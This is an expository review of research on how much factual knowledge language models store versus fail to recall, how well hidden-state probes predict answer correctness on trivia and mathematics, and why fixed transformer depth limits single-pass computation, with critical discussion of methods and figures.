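The capacity ratios are the riskiest results to apply to current models. They come from random facts in uniform biographies, and the largest open model Li tested has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest in the main capacity experiments. The ratios also depend on the model's design and the precision of its parameters. For instance, compressing trained models to 4 bits per parameter reduced capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.

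The effect of repetition and varied wording is more likely to carry over, because Chang and colleagues saw facts build up and fade during the training of a real 7-billion-parameter model. But they used only about 120 invented passages and measured probabilities without testing whether the model could answer questions or a probe could find the facts. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a network without attention. They can only speculate that large models learning many tasks at once go through similar delays.

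Real facts are also connected in ways that the invented ones are not, so a model can partly guess real facts it has never read. It can't do this with the invented biographies, which makes their results easier to interpret. But those results don't show how often a large model's apparent knowledge of an obscure person is only a good guess.

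## Behavioural tests of whether frontier models store a fact

Companies rarely publish the parameters of the strongest models, so outside researchers cannot probe the models' hidden states, but they can still test the models with questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked about each fact in several ways, some much easier than others, to separate facts that a model lacks (empty shelves) from facts that it has stored but fails to recall (lost keys). Their results are the best evidence that missing knowledge causes only a minority of frontier models' errors about rare facts.

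### Testing a fact in its original passage

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen in training. One page is about Love and Money, a Scottish band whose founding bassist was Bobby Paterson. In one test, the model reads the page up to the word "bassist" and continues the text. In the other, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. Neither version includes Paterson's name.

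The model answers each test eight times without thinking. Gemini-2.5-Pro then marks the answers, and the model's grade is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The grade leaves out answers that are too vague or evasive to mark. A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests. The reasoning is that a model must have stored the name if it can usually reproduce it in the setting where it probably learned it.

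To count as knowing the fact, the model must score above 0.5 on each of four questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the musicians from Friends Again. Models take these questions with and without thinking, and the results sort the facts into five profiles:

| Profile (share of facts, %) | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
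|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them. With thinking, this share fell to 11–12%.

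Larger models encoded many more facts. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 model to the 27-billion-parameter one, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Encoding failures accounted for about 87% of the facts that the smallest model did not know even with thinking, but only 13% of those that Gemini-3-Pro did not know.

Missing knowledge remains a likely explanation for many errors in small models. Gekhman and colleagues found that probes and outputs often failed together in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters encoded only 43% and 64% of the Wikipedia facts, even when given the original passage.

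### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking. Accuracy can therefore be much lower for rare facts than for popular ones even when a model has stored nearly all of both, which complicates the link between exposure and accuracy described earlier.

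Rarity still affected storage. Gemini-3-Pro had not encoded 5.5% of the rare facts, compared with 0.5% of the popular ones. With thinking, it recalled about 83% of the rare facts it had encoded. By these figures, missing facts account for roughly a quarter of its remaining failures on rare facts.

Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

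That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Both encoding tests give the model the band and ask for the bassist, so they show only that it has stored the link from Love and Money to Paterson. A reverse multiple-choice question lists Love and Money among the options, so the model could answer it by using the same link to check that band's bassist. Without the options, it has to recall the band from Paterson's name, and it may never have stored a link in that direction. In the larger models, 40–50% of failures were on reverse questions only. Some of the recall failures could therefore be missing knowledge of the reverse link.

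### One success for encoding, four for knowing

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two encoding tests, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. This difference alone creates a gap between the two counts. Suppose a model answers every question about a fact correctly 80% of the time, with or without the passage. It would get at least five of eight answers right, and so pass, on about 94% of questions. It would therefore pass at least one encoding test 99.7% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 79% of the time. About a fifth of such facts would look like recall failures, even though the passage made no difference.

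Only part of the gap comes from the definitions. When Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires every markable answer to be correct, the frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts. They evidently answered very consistently when they had the passage. A fairer comparison leaves out the reverse questions. GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts and answered both direct questions without the passage for about 79%. This gap of about 16 percentage points is roughly half the gap under the full definition.

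Unusual wording does not seem to explain the rest. Each direction had one question worded closely to the Wikipedia text and one in conversational language, and 104 statistical comparisons found no significant difference between them. These comparisons could miss facts that a model recalls under only one wording, because gains and losses would cancel out. The conversational questions also changed the wording much less than the typos and reordered clauses that made truth probes fail in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*.

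### What the passage gives away

A passage may help a model guess a fact it never stored. The passage about Love and Money names three of the four founders and says they formed the band in Glasgow. A model could infer that the bassist probably had a British name and was not one of those three, but that leaves thousands of possible names. Other passages may narrow the choice much more.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts by instructing Gemini-2.5-Pro to select only answers that required factual knowledge. In one of the prompt's examples, "South Africa" is a poor choice after a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, because the city reveals the country. They used further prompts to check that each passage allowed only one correct answer, and 12,031 of 33,709 candidates remained.

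The prompt's standard was not very strict, though. It rates "tennis player" as an excellent choice in a passage that describes Liam Broady, born in 1994, as a British professional. Only one answer is correct there, but a model that had never encountered Broady could guess "footballer" or "tennis player" and have a fair chance of being right.

Requiring a majority of correct answers excludes most lucky guesses. A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would pass a given test only about 6% of the time. But if one guess is much more plausible than the others, a model may make it all eight times. Gemma3-1B, the weakest model, encoded only 14.3% of the facts, which is a rough upper limit on the share that such a small model could guess. GPT-5 is probably much better at guessing. Testing it on similar passages about events after its training cutoff would show how often it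 can pass without having stored the fact.

### Which facts the tests cover

The choice of facts also favoured high encoding rates. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could measure encoding in small models too. Even the rare facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers tend to include in training and other websites often copy. They acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their findings may not apply to other sources. The results don't rule out a much lower encoding rate for facts that appear only in, say, a parish register. Even the best models failed most of Li's hardest questions, which included many obscure facts.

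Passing an encoding test may also not show that a model can use a fact to answer questions. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models could complete a memorised biography but not reliably answer questions about the person, even after fine-tuning. Calderon and colleagues would count such facts as encoded and the failure to answer as a recall failure. They expect better training after the initial phase to repair recall failures, but this may not be possible for some facts.

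### Thinking as an aid to recall

Some encoded facts that models cannot recall directly are still accessible, because models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of them by thinking. Thinking helped most on the types of questions where direct recall was worst. Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5's rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

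Thinking adds no outside information, unlike the passage, because the model writes all of it. But a model might use the thinking to work out or guess an answer it had not stored. As a control, Calderon and colleagues measured how often thinking produced correct answers for facts that had failed the encoding tests. They report this rate as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The shares they published for each profile give a range of 4–19%, which fits the wider range better.

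The contrast is large, but for the best models it is based on few facts. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. The comparison is firmer for GPT-5-mini, which failed to encode about 360. Thinking recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly. The models got the unencoded facts wrong even with the passage, so these facts are also likely to be harder in other ways, and thinking might have helped less with them for that reason.

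Calderon and colleagues considered three possible reasons that thinking helps. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a fact it had already stored.

More varied answers should make a model less likely to get nearly all eight right. But in models trained to think, thinking increased both the share of questions with at least one correct answer and the share with nearly all answers correct, so variety cannot be the main explanation for those models. It may be the main explanation for the three larger Gemma3 models, which were not trained to think and did so only because they were prompted to. With thinking, these models got at least one answer right more often but were less consistent.

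Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues think it unlikely because each question concerns a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning. But in their own example, a model asked where Oasis played their first show might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and infer the right answer without having stored it.

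*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent study that they cite, also found that thinking let models recall more facts. It attributes this to a computational buffer, meaning that the extra tokens allow more computation before the answer, and to factual priming, in which related facts in the thinking make the target easier to retrieve. Priming would resemble the encoding tests, except that the model writes the helpful passage itself.

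### Supplying the first token of an answer

A much shorter cue can also correct many errors. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. The study tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions, excluding one-token answers. The cue corrected 22% to 49% of a model's errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models.

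One token can give away a lot. The correct answers had an average of about three and a half tokens, and the first token averaged three to four characters. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the fact. A cue's information can be measured as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model had given to that token. The researchers did not use this measure, but they did report how highly the models had ranked the correct first token:

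| Model's ranking of the correct first token | Share of errors (%) | Errors corrected by the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 2nd to 5th | 21.6 | 65.5 |
| 6th to 50th | 30.0 | 50.7 |
| 51st to 1,000th | 27.4 | 37.5 |
| Below 1,000th | 13.6 | 30.3 |

Supplying a token that the model ranked second may give it only about 1 bit of information, because that token's probability can be almost one half. Supplying a token ranked below 1,000th gives about 10 bits or more, because its probability must be under 1 in 1,000. That is more information than it takes to pick one university out of 300. The correction rate was highest for errors where the cue could reveal the least, which suggests that these were recall failures. They account for roughly a third of all corrections. For the lowest-ranked tokens, the cue may have supplied much of the answer.

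The results in other languages also suggest that the information in the cue matters. On the same questions, the Qwen models' first tokens averaged 2.6 characters in English and 1.3 in Russian. The cue raised their accuracy by 18–25 points in English but by only 4–7 points in Russian. The models also knew less in Russian, so the shorter cues may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

Random tokens lowered the accuracy of every model, and plausible but wrong tokens lowered it in the two models tested, so starting the reply for the model does not help by itself. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place. For each question, they gave the model the correct first token and, separately, the first token of the other question's answer. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among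 the model's likely candidates, and compared first tokens to which the model had given similar probabilities.

The four models tested this way were more confident when continuing the correct start in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model was equally likely to favour either start whenever it didn't recognise the correct one, it recognised the correct start in only about 20–33% of cases. Even this may overstate its knowledge, because the answer types were so broad that a question about a city could compare the start of the city's name with the start of a river's name. Narrower types made little difference in the one model where the researchers tried them.

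The corrected errors overlapped with those that the models could solve by reasoning. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected and 59% of its errors overall. Sok and colleagues treat one success in 16 as a sign that the fact is encoded, although it could be a guess. They credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, whose encoding tests are stricter because they allow no thinking and require a majority of correct answers.

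A model also has to find the correct start when nobody supplies it. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B begin its answer with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits in turn. At least one of the 36 resulting answers was correct for 64.2% of questions. But choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%, because the model usually still gave a higher probability to its original wrong start.

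### Facts that become inaccessible after fine-tuning

A more direct way to test for recall failures is to start with questions that a model answers correctly and then change the model. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on general multiple-choice exams barely changed. When the researchers tested the same trivia facts in both formats, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on open questions but changed little on multiple choice.

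They then examined 300 trivia questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. The medical training data probably encouraged this, because each of its answers included an explanation. Many of these cases are therefore scoring problems rather than failures to recall a fact, though in others the model named the wrong person or thing.

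Adding four worked examples to the prompt corrected 90% of the 300 answers. If the examples concern other facts, they reveal almost nothing about the answer, unlike a Wikipedia passage or a first token, so the corrections are good evidence that the fine-tuning had not erased most of these facts. The facts behind the other 10% may have been erased, or may have needed a different prompt.

Fine-tuning can damage stored facts themselves, as it seemed to when Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on biographies of new invented people. Chen and colleagues used a larger model and taught it a medical exam format rather than unrelated biographies, which may explain why their results differed. They also selected only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so their 90% recovery rate cannot be applied to the 35% of trivia questions on which the model had failed before any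 fine-tuning.

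## Probes for correctness on reasoning problems

A model that cannot name a band's bassist either never stored the name or fails to recall it. But on a problem that takes several steps, a model may have every fact and skill it needs and still contain no answer until it works one out. Researchers have used correctness probes to test how early a model's hidden states predict whether it will succeed. The probes are often accurate, but much of what they detect seems to be the difficulty of the question.

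### Predictions from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved each model's hidden state at the last token of a question, before it had written anything, and then marked its answer. If μ₁ is the average hidden state for questions the model got right and μ₀ the average for those it got wrong, the probe's direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

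score(h) = (h − ½(μ₁ + μ₀)) · w / ‖w‖

which is high if h lies on the side of the questions the model got right. The researchers learned this direction from the trivia questions in TriviaQA and tested it on other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same trivia results that read only the text of the question, as encoded by a separate model. The table gives AUROCs, with ranges covering all six models:

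| Dataset | Subject | Probe | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Question text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Notable People | Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.71 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Medals | Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Arithmetic | Sums such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.84 | 0.34–0.53 |
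| GSM8K | School word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56–0.60 |

The direction transferred well to cities and birth years, but its accuracy on GSM8K was close to chance, no matter how many trivia questions the researchers trained it on. The probe did well on simple sums, so the difficulty was not with mathematics in general. GSM8K problems need several operations in a row, and a model can complete only a limited number in one forward pass. The models answered 11% to 44% of these problems correctly, probably because the researchers did not prompt them to reason step by step.

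Directions learned from GSM8K itself classified 65–67% of its questions correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. (The models were usually wrong, so a score of 50% suggests that these figures weight right and wrong answers equally.) The hidden states therefore contained some information about success on word problems, but little that this simple probe could read.

The text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, and a more powerful version beat it for all six. So on familiar questions, the wording alone was enough to predict success. The probe beat the classifier when the subject changed, which is better evidence that the probe was detecting something about the model.

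That something may be familiarity. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer, and those questions had the lowest scores, below the ones that the models answered incorrectly. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. This resembles the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown entities. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, which would itself lower those questions' scores.

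### The first few tokens of a solution

Success in mathematics looks much more predictable once a model has begun to write. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined the length of the text so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token, reached 0.59. David concludes that the model assesses its chance of success almost immediately.

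Four tokens are too few to contain any of the solution, so the probe may have relied only on the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A predictor that used only a problem's group would rank a random success above a random failure 59% of the time and tie 36% of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.59 + 0.36/2, or 0.77. Most of the probe's advantage over guessing could therefore come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, but problems within each group also differ in difficulty. David did not include a baseline that used only the question.

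The labels are another problem. David stopped every solution after 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. The model failed on only about 620 problems, so many of the failures may have been unfinished solutions. If so, the probe could have been predicting how long a solution would be.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how much a token limit can affect whether a model solves a problem. Among the MATH problems that the 3-billion-parameter model Ministral-3 did not solve almost at once, it solved none with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192. A small Gemma 4 model solved 10–12% whatever the limit. Ministral-3 had mostly failed because it ran out of tokens, while Gemma 4 seems to have been unable to solve the problems. Both kinds of failure would get the same label in a probe's training data.

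### Separating difficulty from progress

An AUROC compares successes with failures, and each pair may come from the same problem or from different ones. Bulut splits the score accordingly:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If λ is 0.02, a predictor that scores 0.5 within problems and 0.87 between them still has a pooled AUROC of about 0.86. David's experiment has one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and the result cannot show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

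Bulut rebuilt a published early-token probe of this kind and tested it on problems with several attempts each. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 when all attempts were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that didn't use the solution being judged reached an AUROC of 0.873, as high as many published probes.

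In a separate test on two small models, Bulut's baseline used the problem's difficulty level, topic and wording, and the identity of the model answering. Adding 15 measures of the model's internal activity and output over the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test set had only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Because the 15 measures were summaries, a probe trained on the full hidden states might have found more.

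Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report better evidence that a probe can detect something about a particular attempt. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In four ordinary models, wrong solutions had higher error scores on average. The difference, divided by the spread of the scores, ranged from 0.13 (very small) to 0.69 (moderate). But only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, right solutions had higher error scores on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

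They also compared the hidden states with the visible text. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the hidden state after the first reasoning step reached 0.787, while a classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.590. The hidden state evidently contained more information than the words did. But it also contained information from the question, which the text classifier did not see, so the gap does not prove that the model had detected an error.

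A better method of reading the text can narrow such gaps. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times for each token. It reports that, in comparisons across questions, hidden states do not beat every method that reads only the visible text.

### Judging intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and then try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such words to divide solutions into chunks, had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answer in each chunk, and trained probes on the hidden state of the chunk's last token. The probes were small neural networks, though a linear probe was often good enough. These are the AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

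| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

AIME is a mathematics competition, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles. The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic, but even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67 on it, so logic was hard for the probes even without transfer. The AIME results are less certain because the test set had only 30 problems.

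These scores are much higher than the 0.50–0.60 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on GSM8K, but the studies differ in more than timing. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics or logic rather than trivia, and their models reasoned at length before answering. A fair test of the effect of timing would use the same model and problems and train a separate probe at each point.

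Zhang and colleagues made part of that comparison by training probes at different points within a chunk. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. The AUROC was also higher for probes closer to the answer. About 77% of the answers in the training set were correct, so a classifier that always predicted "correct" might do nearly as well as the best probe.

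Difficulty may explain part of these results too. The MATH test set had 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 problems, so nearly all the answer pairs used to compute the AUROC come from different problems. Zhang and colleagues report neither a text-only baseline nor a control for difficulty. They do show that stopping the model once the probe was confident in an answer saved about 24% of the tokens, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. But a predictor of difficulty could also save tokens by stopping the model early on easy problems.

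### Finding the step where a solution fails

Knowing how difficult a problem is doesn't help find the step where a solution goes wrong, because every step belongs to the same problem. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* tested whether probes can find that step in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, using about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. The researchers had the model continue each wrong solution from many points, usually eight times per point and sometimes 16. They counted a step as the one that made the solution fail if almost none of the continuations from that step onwards reached the right answer.

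This procedure sorts wrong solutions into three kinds. The table gives their shares in one set of 22,877 wrong solutions by the smaller model, and how often a correctness probe missed them by giving the finished solution at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Kind of wrong solution | Where the model could still succeed | Share (%) | Missed, 4B (%) | Missed, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Nowhere, even from the start | 55 | 72 | 80 |
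| Fatal step | Only before a certain step | 39 | 71 | 82 |
| Near miss | At every point tested | 5 | 49 | 47 |

Capability gaps are the closest equivalent here to absent knowledge, and the probe missed most of them. In these cases, the model could not solve the problem, and the probe detected too little sign of error in its hidden states to reject the answer. However, most solutions in the data were correct, so even a well-calibrated probe would score many wrong ones above 50%. The label "capability gap" is also provisional because each continuation was limited to 4,096 tokens, and Ministral-3's results show that a model can solve problems it seemed unable to solve when the limit is raised.

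The same probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A text-only classifier that used 11 features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or retraced its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Removing the influence of length, difficulty, problem source and answer form lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.73 and 0.72. Much, but not all, of the probe's success therefore came from features visible in the problem and solution.

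None of the individual probes beat a simple rule that places the fatal step a fixed fraction of the way through every solution. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the fatal step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the rule. An average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups, so the hidden states may contain a little information about where the fatal step is.

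These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' success at judging intermediate answers. Their probes had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, mostly across different problems, and could use difficulty, signs of hesitation, or conflicts between the answer and earlier steps. To find a fatal step, a probe has to compare steps within one solution. Whether a step is fatal also depends on what the model would write next, and a hidden state may not determine whether the model will later correct a sign error.

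Even how a probe ranks different failures depends on its training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe rated a solution with a fatal step above a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe on the same layers, trained on the success rates of continuations, did so only 40% of the time, though its design also differed in other ways.

Another classifier did weakly detect whether a problem was beyond the model. It used a sparse decomposition of the activations in several layers during one failed attempt. In the larger model, it distinguished capability gaps from fatal steps with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline that didn't use hidden states.

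### Predicting an error without having the answer

As with rare facts, a correctness probe can predict failure on a problem even if the hidden state does not contain the right answer. None of the probes in these studies had to rank a right answer above plausible wrong ones.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the error signal could pick out a correct solution. They sampled 12 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice, with 70% accuracy compared with 72%. For about 90% of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was correct, so the probe usually had a correct one to choose. A probe that mainly detects difficulty would fail in this way, because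 difficulty is the same for all 12 solutions to a problem.

Telling the models that an answer needed revising did not help much either. Accuracy rose by one point even when the researchers asked for revisions only after wrong answers. The models rarely corrected an answer after a warning, as one would expect if they had no better answer available at that moment.

If a signal becomes readable only as the model writes, the writing may have produced the information. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this, since their probes improved as the model neared its answer. Their probe also did much worse on an ordinary Llama model that writes short solutions, which they take as a sign that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The difference could also arise because long solutions, with their repeated checks, give a probe more evidence.

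Bulut measured the value of written steps more directly by comparing two ways of using the same number of tokens. The model either continued from a long stretch of its own reasoning or started over. In all nine cases where the token counts matched exactly, continuing gave more correct answers. The written steps therefore contained progress that the model would otherwise have had to repeat. Four more cases had no exact match. In 11 of the 13 cases overall, a fresh start with enough tokens also reached a success rate of at least 75%. The model therefore already had the skills to solve most of these problems, but it still needed to write out the work.

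## Why transformer depth limits what one pass can compute

Models often need to write out their work even on problems they have the skills to solve, partly because of the transformer's design. A model with 32 layers applies the same 32 layers to every token, whether the problem takes two steps or two thousand. Each layer works on all positions in the text at once, so one pass can do a huge number of operations in parallel. But an operation that needs the result of another usually has to wait for a later layer. If a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the layers allow, no hidden state from that pass will contain the answer for a probe to find.

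### Composing 64 permutations

A permutation of five cups in a row is a rule for rearranging them, such as "swap the first two". Composing permutations means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying them out one after another. The order matters. If a ball is under the first cup, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3, but making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2.

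Five cups have 120 possible permutations, so a table showing the result of every ordered pair of permutations has 14,400 entries. A model could memorise the whole table and still have to work out the result of a long sequence of permutations.

Composing 64 permutations by keeping a running result takes 63 steps, each depending on the one before. Combining neighbours in pairs is faster, and it gives the same result because the grouping does not matter as long as the order stays the same. The 64 permutations become 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so the method takes six rounds. There are still 63 compositions, but those within a round do not depend on each other and can happen at the same time. A sequence of n permutations takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

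The number of layers per round depends on how the transformer does the pairing. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that needs four layers per round plus a fixed five. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes one for a similar task that needs one layer per round plus one extra, with hidden states that widen slowly as the sequence gets longer.

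| Method | Layers for 64 permutations | Longest sequence with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, one layer per step | 63 | 33 |
| In pairs, four layers per round plus five | 29 | 64 |
| In pairs, one layer per round plus one | 7 | about 2.1 billion |

With four layers per round, a sequence of 65 permutations needs a seventh round and 33 layers in total, one more than the model has. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives a maximum of 107 permutations for 32 layers, but that figure doesn't round the number of rounds up to a whole number. An 80-layer model could handle 262,144 permutations.

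Mathematicians chose the weights in these constructions, so they show what 32 layers could do if training found the right weights. A better method might do more with the same 32 layers. Pairing needs more rounds as the sequence grows, so any fixed model eventually has too few layers for it. Researchers have turned to complexity theory to show that the same is true of every other method.

### TC0, NC1 and P

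Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. For transformers, the most useful comparison is with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the circuit takes to run if all the gates that can work in parallel do so.

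TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n (as n² or n³, say, but not as 2ⁿ). Each gate can read any number of inputs, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, let the circuit count. Adding up a long list of whole numbers is in TC0.

NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow in proportion to log n. The permutation problem is in NC1 because each composition takes a small circuit of fixed size, and composing the permutations in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. P is the class of problems an ordinary computer program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if every step depends on the one before.

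TC0 is contained in NC1, which is contained in P. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that even whether TC0 equals P is still open. Most known limits on transformers therefore depend on an unproved conjecture.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that, for a text of n tokens, each hidden state has at most c log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. That is enough to record a few positions in the text, but not to store the whole text.

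The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. A function that reads c log₂ n bits has only

2^(c log₂ n) = n^c

possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a complete lookup table for it, with one gate for each possible input. Such a table takes only three levels of gates, however complicated the function is. Attention also requires sums over all n positions, which circuits that can count are able to compute at some fixed depth s. One transformer layer takes three lookups and two sums, and turning the tokens into vectors takes one more lookup. For a model with L layers, this gives

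circuit depth = 3 + (9 + 2s) × L

A 32-layer model becomes a circuit of depth 291 + 64s, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million. The result holds for any attention function and any weights, so training cannot change it.

The assumptions about arithmetic are less secure. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier proofs add all the numbers exactly and round only at the end, while real hardware rounds after every addition. They prove that the TC0 limit still holds with this repeated rounding if the model uses fixed-point numbers, but leave the question open for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision. If the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, they find a tighter limit, AC0. This is TC0 without majority gates, and no AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string contains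 an odd or even number of ones.

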